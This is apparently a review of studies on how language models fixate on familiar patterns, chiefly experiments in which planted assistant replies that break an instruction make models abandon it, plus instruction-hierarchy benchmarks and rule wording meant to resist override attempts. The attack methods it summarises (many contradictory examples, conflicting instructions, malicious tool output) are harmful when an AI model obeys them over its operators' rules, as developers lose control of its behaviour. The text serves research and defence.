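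Poor performance after a rule change could mean that a model is rigid, or that it never identified the new rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) helps to separate these explanations by measuring how often a model returns to a rule that feedback has already eliminated. It also counts errors that follow three correct answers in a row, when the model appears to have found the rule and then lost it. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025), however, reports human-level flexibility in models that also process images.

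The clearest evidence comes from agents. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave four models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. The tools' names and descriptions gave no hint which group it was. Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The run then split into three 25-turn branches. Group B stayed reliable in one, group A became reliable again in another, and group C became reliable for the first time in the third.

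The table gives the share of turns in these branches on which the agent completed its task, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | Only C works |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

The branch in which B keeps working is a good control because it has the same opening and number of turns. Input length therefore cannot explain the losses (first column minus last), which are 40 percentage points for MiMo, 28 for DeepSeek, 41 for Gemini and 11 for GPT-5.5. Part of the reluctance to use C may be sensible, since an agent that had tried it earlier would have seen it fail, but this reason becomes weaker over 25 turns in which B fails too.

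GPT-5.5 did well mainly because it often called several tool groups in the same turn. A turn counted as complete if at least one call went to the reliable group and the agent met the task's other requirements. GPT-5.5 kept to one fixed combination of groups in only 9% of the periods after a change, compared with 50% to 66% for the other models. Hedging this way protects against a set effect but adds unnecessary calls.

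Ye also instructed the agent to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. When C was the reliable group, the share of turns on which the agent left C out fell from 18% to 0% for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to 0% for DeepSeek. It fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini, and rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo. Telling a model exactly when to change method can eliminate the problem in some models, though the figures with the instruction come from only eight runs per model.

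In this experiment, as in an extinction problem, the old method visibly fails, so the results do not apply directly to constraints that forbid a method that still works.

### Word puzzles with misleading clues

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), used puzzles that contain the misleading material themselves. They come from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where contestants have to sort 16 words into four groups of four. The setters deliberately include words that seem to belong together but don't. One puzzle contains Churchill, Marx and Castro, which look like a group of historical figures, but each belongs to a different group.

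The show's contestants completely solved 285 of the 494 puzzles and found 71% of the groups. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved at most 7 of the puzzles and found at most 14% of the groups. GPT-4's scores are no guide to how current models perform.

To find out how much the misleading clues contributed, the researchers swapped groups at random between puzzles, which kept the groups intact but broke up most of the deliberate traps. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4 then found 30% of the groups instead of 12%, and solved 59 puzzles instead of 6. The traps clearly mattered, but GPT-4 still missed most of the groups, so fixation cannot have been its only difficulty. Many groups require knowledge of British culture, such as the names of professional snooker players. In another version, built from synonyms and simple categories, GPT-4 solved 471 puzzles, but that version also required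 much less specialised knowledge.

The puzzle's words pull GPT-4 towards a wrong group by activating associations it learned in training, rather than a practised method. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from one to ten did not help on the original puzzles. On the version with simple categories, GPT-4 solved 471 puzzles without examples but 279 with three, while GPT-3.5 improved from 337 to 415. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that similar words in the examples could also act as misleading clues, but their study had no neutral examples to test this.

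### Altered riddles and mathematics problems

Several newer tests change a familiar problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. The models get no practice problems beforehand, so the habit of giving the familiar answer comes from training. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and counting the days is enough to explain it.

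Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. By contrast, 100 people scored higher on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%). In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as having a trick when it had none.

The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by supplying the first 40% of each and asking for the rest. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to answer that riddle correctly (the odds were 1.43 times as high) and less likely to answer the altered version correctly (0.76 times). This is good evidence that the habit comes from training data. The models did not use extended reasoning in this experiment, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so they had little opportunity to revise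 their answers.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but contained no examples. The best of five open models answered 74 of the altered puzzles correctly, just under half, and the worst answered 33. These models were mostly small, but they report that leading systems, which had near-perfect scores on the original puzzles, also did much worse on the altered ones.

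More reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzle questions based on ten familiar puzzle ideas. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the usual answer to a well-known puzzle about breeding rabbits. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typing error.

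To exclude cases in which a model had misread the question, the researchers had a second model check the first 15 paragraphs of each answer for signs that the first model had understood the conditions. The score counts only answers that passed this check. The table gives the score for four models with and without extended reasoning. DeepSeek's figures come from two models, V3 and R1.

| Model | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with | Altered AIME problems, without | Altered AIME problems, with |
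|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% |

Only 34 of the altered problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the smaller differences in the last two columns could be chance, but Qwen3's losses are too large for that. The smaller version, Qwen3-32B, scored 33% on the altered AIME problems with extended reasoning. Assuring the model that the question contained no errors and telling it to follow the instructions raised this to between 38% and 45%, depending on which of three hints was used. Cutting the reasoning short raised it to 54%, but reduced the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. Limiting reasoning is therefore a poor remedy, because users seldom know in advance which problems need little thought.

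In these cases, models ignored stated conditions, so the cases are closer to constraint violations than the equations or the tool experiment. But the models had these habits before the prompt, and the cases give no estimate of how much three solved examples would add.

### Medical questions

Doctors also rely on familiar patterns, and a patient may differ from the usual case in one decisive respect. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of case descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first, but replaces the symptoms or findings that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor. The competitor is then the right answer. Their main measure is

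trap rate = P(old diagnosis on the altered case | correct diagnosis on the original case).

Like a neutral condition, this removes cases the model could not diagnose in the first place. The table divides the remaining cases, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Original case correct | Of these: altered case correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave a third diagnosis |
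|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to associations between symptoms and common diseases that the models learned in training. They also argue that larger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily trapped, but this fits badly with their finding of no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. The altered case also still contains much of the evidence for the old diagnosis, so a model without any fixed habit could make the same errors by giving too little weight to the decisive finding. Four physicians judged 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs valid, so badly written cases can explain only a small part of the result.

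*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 multiple-choice questions written so that a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. DeepSeek-R1 was fully released in January 2025, and the other models dated from 2024 or earlier.

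Kim and colleagues also attribute these errors to training, but their prompts contained worked examples from MMLU, a collection of conventional exam questions. These examples could themselves encourage the familiar response, as the earlier problems do in the water-jar task, so the errors may come partly from the prompt. Repeating the test without the examples, and again with neutral ones of the same length, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

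## Repeated examples that contradict an instruction

The riddles and medical questions reveal little about the influence of examples, because the models' habits came mostly from training. Camassa and Shiller used examples in the conversation to create the habit, and stated a rule that contradicted it. They also varied the number of contradictory examples, much as Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems for people.

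### The test and its main results

Every conversation begins with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message contains an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA", followed by a factual question. The researchers prepared the assistant's replies, which all break the instruction, for example by answering "EU". The user never objects and asks the next question. After the last prepared reply, the user asks one more question, which the model answers itself.

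Camassa and Shiller tested 12 different numbers of prepared replies: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 and 50. They ran 35 sets of questions for each combination of model, instruction and number of replies, so each model completed 420 conversations per instruction. The main experiment covered 13 models and 13 instructions, or about 71,000 conversations.

Five instructions required a fixed phrase. One required "USA", while the examples used "EU". The other four came from two pairs, "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Each phrase was used once as the instruction and once as the pattern in the examples. The remaining eight required a full response. The model had to translate the question into Russian or French, write in a casual or formal style, program in JavaScript or Python, or mention that it liked or disliked being helpful.

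For ten of the models, the table gives the instruction-following rate averaged over all 12 lengths, and the smallest number of contradictory replies at which the model followed the instruction at most half the time. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the model without extended reasoning.

| Model | Fixed phrase, average | 50% or lower at | Full response, average | 50% or lower at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
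| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 27% | – | 43% | – |

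With fixed phrases, a single contradictory reply reduced four of the 13 models to following the instruction 50% of the time or less. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 contradictory replies. Camassa and Shiller can't explain why the two Llama models did so much better than the rest. They suggest the reason may be Meta's training on system prompts, the format of its conversations or the choice of training data.

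The averages depend on which lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths have eight replies or fewer, so a model that always followed the instruction up to eight replies and never did at longer lengths would average 50%. If every length from 1 to 50 counted equally, the same model would average 16%. The length at which a model's rate falls to 50% can also mislead. GPT-5.2 averaged only 57% on full responses but did not fall to 50% until 43 replies, so its rate must have stayed a little above half for most of the range. That would happen if it nearly always followed some instructions and rarely followed others.

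Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On fixed phrases, the rate for GPT-5.2 without reasoning is 10% in the main results but 17% in the comparison with its reasoning version. The rate for the reasoning version is 64% in one place and 53% in another. After three contradictory replies, six models are above 50% according to the text, but only four according to the table. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, but they make the order of the models in between less certain.

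### Answers that repeat and answers that vary

Unlike fixed phrases, full responses require the model to address the question, and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller designed two more tasks to find out which difference matters and ran them on three models.

In the classification task, the user asks for each question to be labelled "science" or "humanities", but every prepared reply is "economics". The model has to read the question, but its answer is a single word. In the facts task, the user asks for one to three sentences about a random animal, whatever the question, but the prepared replies are about geography. A second version swaps the topics. In both versions, the answers vary but don't depend on the question.

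| Instruction-following rate | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Facts about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Full responses | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question added 7 to 12 percentage points to the rate for fixed phrases, while varied sentences added 32 to 84. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is what makes a model robust. Llama 3.3 does not fit this conclusion, because its rate fell from 99% to 51% and 73% when the answers varied. Camassa and Shiller describe Llama 3.3 as close to its ceiling on both new tasks, but this is true only of classification. Llama 3.1 also did worse on full responses than on fixed phrases, though the other 11 models in the main experiment did better.

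The facts task changes both the length and the variety of the answers. Testing a long paragraph repeated word for word, or a different single word each time, would separate the two. Camassa and Shiller suspect that attention heads that copy repeated text cause the weakness of fixed phrases. If so, software that attaches one-word labels to thousands of documents is more exposed than an assistant that writes paragraphs. The sorting task lies between these cases, since its three programs can differ in most respects and still all call `sorted`.

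### Phrases that fit a model's training

The content of the instruction also affected how often models followed it. Models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and the instruction to say "I hate being helpful" in 18%. The rates were 33% for saying the earth is round and 23% for saying it is flat.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Across the two pairs of phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the friendly or true instruction 87% of the time and the unfriendly or false one 6% of the time. The gap between these rates was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2 and close to zero for most of the others.

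Opus seems to have said the friendly or true sentence almost regardless of whether the instruction or the examples called for it. Reversing the instruction also reverses the examples, so the test cannot show whether Opus was more willing to follow an agreeable instruction or less willing to copy a disagreeable example. The test also has no condition without contradictory replies, so it cannot rule out that Opus would have refused to say "I hate being helpful" even without them. "USA" is a better measure because training gives a model little reason to favour either answer. The published averages imply that Opus followed that instruction about 60% of the time.

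The pattern is weaker for full responses, where models had to mention liking or disliking helpfulness. The gap averaged 4 points. It was 1 point for Opus and 48 for GPT-5.2, while Kimi K2 had a 51-point gap in the opposite direction. So training can help a model follow an instruction despite contradictory examples, but how much it helps depends on the model and the kind of answer. It would help little with a rule against `sorted`, because nothing in ordinary programming makes the function objectionable.

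### Capability, training and reasoning

Benchmark scores did not reliably predict robustness. Camassa and Shiller compared the models' instruction-following rates with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and IFBench, a test of following instructions that a program can check. With fixed phrases, neither score correlated significantly with the instruction-following rate. With full responses, the correlation was 0.55 for IFBench (*p* = .052) and 0.35 for GPQA (*p* = .24). Thirteen models are too few to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence interval for the IFBench correlation runs from about 0 to 0.84, and the two abilities could be unrelated or closely related.

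The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 3.1 at three stages of training, which allows a more direct comparison. After supervised fine-tuning alone, OLMo's rate was 4% on both kinds of task. Preference training raised it to 11% on fixed phrases and 22% on full responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers a program can verify, left both figures unchanged.

Preference training helped OLMo most when there was only one contradictory reply, raising its rate of following the instruction from 43% to 85% on fixed phrases and from 30% to 94% on full responses. By 16 replies, all three versions had fallen to zero on fixed phrases. OLMo is only one model, and other developers' preference data may contain more or fewer conflicts of this kind.

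Extended reasoning helped both models in which the researchers tested it.

| Model | Fixed phrase, without | Fixed phrase, with | Full response, without | Full response, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

This contrasts with the altered mathematics problems and puzzles, where extended reasoning often made models return to the familiar version they had learned in training. Here the instruction and the examples are both in the conversation, so a model that writes out its reasoning can compare them. Hermes-4 still failed to follow the instruction in about a third of trials, sometimes after its reasoning had reached the instructed answer.

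### Models' predictions about themselves

Camassa and Shiller also repeated the fixed-phrase test with an extra message before the last question, in which they asked the model whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The models' predictions were correct 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been correct about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

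Most errors were failures to predict obedience. The models predicted it in 14.3% of trials, about half as often as they obeyed. Llama 3.3 predicted obedience in 14% of trials and obeyed in 93%. A developer who asked Llama 3.3 whether a set of examples was likely to override a rule would usually get the wrong answer.

Making a prediction also changed what some models did next. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33% and Kimi K2's from 13% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14% and Llama 3.1's from 89% to 66%. The paper reports an average fall of 2.6 points, but its figures for the individual models average to a fall of 0.6. The extra message mentioned the instruction again just before the last question, so it may have worked as a reminder. It also mentioned the pattern, and a model that had just predicted it would copy the pattern may have been more likely to do so.

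### Distance from the instruction

Camassa and Shiller did not include conversations of the same length with neutral replies, so their test cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the growing distance between the instruction and the last question.

Ordinary conversations weaken instructions somewhat. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and found that they followed constraints less accurately as the conversations got longer. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a system prompt told a small Qwen model to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. Over eight turns, the share of its replies in French fell from 90% to between 81% and 87%, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. These conversations contained no planted English replies, but the model's own occasional lapses could have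 served as examples.

Several results suggest that distance from the instruction is not the main cause of the steep declines in Camassa and Shiller's test. Fifty short questions with one-word answers fill only a page or two, and some models stopped following the instruction after one or two questions. Most models also followed it more often when the replies were full responses than when they were fixed phrases, even though full responses push the instruction further back.

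A contradiction can even take effect immediately after the instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They measured how likely it was to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" with each word. Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

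A single sentence between the instruction and the question could reverse this, whether it used the words in the opposite way to the instruction or was an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs". The reversal is easier to defend after the ordinary sentence, because the instruction never said that "mouse" had lost its usual meaning. The same sentences had almost no effect without an instruction to contradict.

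The most useful comparison comes from the IHEval experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues put formatting rules in the system prompt and varied one earlier exchange between the user and the model. The scores below are averages for six models, most of them released in 2024.

| Earlier exchange | Score for following the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 83.5 |
| Reply follows the rule | 79.6 |
| Reply breaks the rule | 68.9 |
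| User asks for a different format and the reply breaks the rule | 59.5 |

Adding one earlier exchange that followed the rule lowered the score by 3.9 points, and having the reply in that exchange break the rule lowered it by another 10.7. Distance is unlikely to explain the 10.7-point drop, because both conditions contain one earlier exchange, which puts the rule about equally far from the latest question. However, that figure may slightly overstate the harm, because the comparison is with a reply that follows the rule rather than a neutral one.

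### Evidence that the rule no longer applies

Models may also copy contradictory replies because they infer that the user no longer wants the rule followed. Camassa and Shiller tested this possibility in an appendix by adding an explanation to the instruction. They told the model that the user would "hardcode the assistant's outputs", that this would eventually stop, and that the model should take care to give the instructed answer.

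They compared six models on the "USA" instruction, with 15 trials per length and random sampling in place of the most probable token.

| Model | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

GPT-5.2's rates are much higher here than in the main results, probably because this comparison used its reasoning version. Five of the six models improved, which suggests that some of the copying comes from misunderstanding what the user wants. But even after the user explained where the replies came from, Gemini still copied the pattern nearly every time and Gemma-3 27B did so in most trials. For these two models, such a misunderstanding can account for only a small part of the violations.

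Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's drop to chance in a small sample, but this is unlikely. Even if each condition had only 15 trials, a drop from 15 correct answers to 8 would happen less than 1% of the time if the explanation made no difference. The explanation names the forbidden answer, which may have made Llama more likely to give it. The instruction to take care also repeats the rule, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation or the repetition helped the other models.

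### Priority for the system prompt

In Camassa and Shiller's test, the instruction is in a user message. The caption to their diagram calls it a system instruction, but the method description and full prompts do not. Developers usually put lasting rules in the system prompt, and models might follow a rule there more reliably despite contradictory replies. The experiment gives no evidence either way, and studies of conflicts between system and user instructions reach different conclusions.

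Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, gave 1,200 requests with incompatible constraints to six models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, the system prompt might require at least 10 sentences and the user fewer than five. The models satisfied a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it, but when the two constraints conflicted, they satisfied the one in the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

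More recent models do better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on requests that tried to make a model break a rule in its system prompt. On average, the models obeyed the rule 84.6% of the time, and GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time. Compliance with rules about methods varied widely. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

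Three models appear in both this benchmark and Camassa and Shiller's test, although the Qwen versions may differ.

| Model | Rule against a user's request | Rule against repeated fixed phrases | Rule against repeated full responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91% | 64% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60% | 1% | 32% |

The tests differ in their tasks and in where the rule appears, so the gaps are only a rough guide. A model that refuses a direct request to break a rule may still copy prepared replies that break one. Developers train models to rank instructions from different sources, but a prepared reply contains no instruction to rank.

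Moving a rule into the system prompt can make models less likely to follow it. Laddha and colleagues placed the same policy at the start of a conversation, as either a system message or a labelled user message. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, all 14 models followed the system version less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be that the conversation format puts tool descriptions next to the system version, since the difference did not appear in tasks about output format. When later instructions conflicted with a system policy, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed the policy in 63% and 76% of cases, while Alibaba's Qwen models followed it in fewer than half.

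Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Camassa and Shiller published their results in May 2026. No published study appears to have tested those models with the same design. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that high scores on direct conflicts between instructions are not a substitute for such a test.

### Putting the rule after the examples

Most measurements of prompt changes come from conflicts between two instructions, so they apply to contradictory examples only by analogy. The best evidence for placing a rule late comes from Zhang and colleagues. In one version of their conversations, the user asked for one format and then, in the latest message, for another. The models scored an average of 84.2 on the second format, compared with 85.9 when they received that request in a single message.

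The earlier reply in this version resembles an example that used to be valid, because the user had asked for a different format at the time. One such example did almost no harm. Models learn in training that users change their minds, so it makes sense for them to follow the latest request. This result doesn't show whether they would do equally well after 50 replies in the old format.

Laddha and colleagues moved a system policy from the beginning of the conversation to a position after the competing instruction. The share of conflicts in which the model followed the policy rose by 20 to 48 percentage points in the Qwen 3 models and by 12 to 20 in gpt-oss. Even so, only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations followed the policy in a majority of conflicts. The newer Qwen 3.5 models do not accept a late system message, so developers would have to repeat the policy in a user message. A late position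 also makes models more likely to follow a malicious instruction in a tool's output.

Another option is to repeat the instruction at every turn. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction, includes ten-turn conversations in which the instruction appears either once or at every turn. When it appeared only in the first turn, one of the paper's trained models stopped expressing the requested concept from the second turn onwards. This result comes from one specially trained model, so it does not show how much repetition would help an ordinary one.

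*Retcon* (2026) describes a more thorough change, in which software rewrites the conversation before each call to the model so that an instruction precedes every turn, including past ones. Each earlier turn then becomes an example of following an instruction. The method controlled replies more accurately than ordinary examples did, but it made the prompt longer. In the sorting task, a developer could insert "any method is allowed" before each of the three old solutions and the ban on `sorted` before the fourth request, so that the old solutions would no longer look like breaches of the new rule.

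### Stating which instruction wins

Stating a general order of priority did little to help older models. Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt that gave system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Llama-3.1 70B's average score on conflicting instructions rose from 14.0 to 17.1. GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on language tasks and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tool use.

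Attaching a priority to each instruction has worked better in recent models. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models to follow the one with the lowest number when they conflicted. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the correct one 95% of the time with extended reasoning and 76% without it. When the researchers counted replies that followed neither instruction as failures, no model reliably kept even two levels of priority in order 95% of the time. A prepared reply has no number, so a developer would also have to tell the model that past replies carry no authority. Camassa and Shiller told their models something similar, with the mixed results described above.

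Strengthening the wording of a single rule has worked better. McCauley and colleagues compared plain rules with versions that also told the model to ignore attempts to override them. On 99 scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen3 235B's compliance rose from 33% to 71%, while GPT 5.4's was already at 98%. When the rule also gave exact wording for a refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, but that score counts a reply as a failure if it follows the rule without using that wording.

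Geng and colleagues obtained smaller, less consistent gains by adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. On short prompts, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 47% to 64% and Llama 70B's from 14% to 32%, but Qwen 7B's rose only from 10% to 12%. On longer, more detailed prompts, GPT-4o gained 5 points.

The researchers also put two conflicting constraints in one message and presented one as backed by a chief executive, a scientific journal or 90% of experts. They report that such cues influence models more than the division between system and user messages does. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The researchers swapped the order of the constraints and the attribution between trials, so a model that ignored the cues would choose the backed constraint 50% of the time. Qwen chose the chief executive's constraint 54% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it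 32% of the time. Expert backing was the only cue that led all three tested models to choose the backed constraint more than half the time (62% to 78%).

### Fewer examples, or better ones

Removing contradictory examples should help most where a model still follows the instruction despite a few of them. OLMo followed 94% of full-response instructions after one contradictory reply but no more than half after three. A developer would have to remove every contradictory reply for the four models that fell to 50% or lower after a single fixed phrase.

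The effect of using fewer examples depends on the task. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples without any conflicting rule. On school-level mathematics and science questions, a few examples brought most of the benefit. With examples that included written reasoning, Llama 3.3's accuracy on GPQA stopped improving after four and then declined. But when Llama 3.1 8B sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, it kept improving until each category had 50 to 70 examples, or several thousand in total. For a task like this, checking the examples against the rule is better than deleting them.

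In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing a reply that broke a rule with one that followed it raised the average score by 10.7 points. But in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, a sentence that agreed with the instruction added almost nothing to the instruction's own effect. Examples that follow a rule may therefore help mainly by replacing ones that contradict it. In the sorting task, a developer could rewrite the three old solutions as handwritten loops, so the model would have no call to `sorted` to copy.

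## How a model weighs examples against an instruction

Camassa and Shiller measured how often models copy replies that break an instruction, but their measurements don't explain why. There are two main explanations. Parts of the network may complete repeated text mechanically, regardless of the instruction. Or the model may treat each example as evidence of what the user wants, and after enough examples infer that the user wants it to follow the pattern.

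Both explanations could be partly true, since a model might use the same mechanism to copy text and to weigh evidence, but they predict different behavior. If the model is copying mechanically, it shouldn't matter what the examples mean or who wrote them. If it is inferring the user's wishes, the examples should stop affecting its output once they no longer reveal anything about those wishes.

### How a network copies repeated text

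Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each available position a weight and passes on mostly information from the positions with the largest weights.

An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, write the rule as [… A, B, … A] → B. If token B followed token A earlier, and A now appears again, the head predicts B. This takes three steps:

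1. In an earlier layer, a head at B attends to the token just before it and stores a record of A at B's position.
2. When A appears again, a head in a later layer searches for a position that holds a record of A, and finds B.
3. That head copies B to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because before the first step nothing at B's position connects it to the second A.

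In Camassa and Shiller's "USA" test, the same marker opens each assistant turn, and the prepared reply "EU" follows it. The marker is A and "EU" is B. When the marker appears again after the last question, an induction head could find "EU" after up to 50 earlier markers. The instruction contains "USA", but after different words, so the same search does not find it. In the sorting task, the rule would favour `sorted` after `return` if the earlier solutions contained that sequence.

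*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Copying from earlier in the text improves that score a great deal, because ordinary text repeats itself, but the score is a weaker measure of how well a model learns a task from examples.

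### Heads that carry a task

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo", even though the word isn't in the prompt. Researchers explain this with function vectors, patterns of activity inside the network that represent a task, such as naming a capital, rather than a particular word. Adding a task's vector to the network's activity can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

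Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the heads that carry function vectors, they gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, which hid the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples and scored the head by how much this helped:

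score = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled examples).

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by fixing their outputs at an average value, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Accuracy fell sharply without the function-vector heads. It also fell without the induction heads, but mainly because some heads do both jobs. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest 2% of function-vector heads intact lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

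*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B, which had to tell patterned sequences, such as XHXH, from random ones. Disabling three or more of the strongest induction heads cut the share of patterned sequences the model recognised by 53% to 77%, depending on the task. But these tasks test pattern-spotting, which induction heads are good at. On the letter tasks, disabling three heads also improved recognition of random sequences, so part of the loss may be due to the model answering "random" more often.

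A training experiment separates copying from task learning more directly. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on the 32% of tokens it could have predicted by copying. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The table gives the average accuracy of both models on 34 tasks with five examples each.

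| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Model trained to copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Some may share the correct answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None share the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model evidently got part of its score by copying answers from the examples, and it did worse when every answer it could copy was wrong. The other model learned tasks from examples about as well or better, with much weaker copying. It might therefore be less likely to repeat "EU" when an instruction rules that out, but none of these experiments included an instruction.

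Induction heads are a plausible explanation for fixed phrases such as "EU", but a poor one for varied replies. If earlier replies were in French and the model translates a new question into French, most of the words it writes are new to the conversation. A function vector for "translate into French" could produce that reply without any judgement about what the user wants.

### False examples and swapped labels

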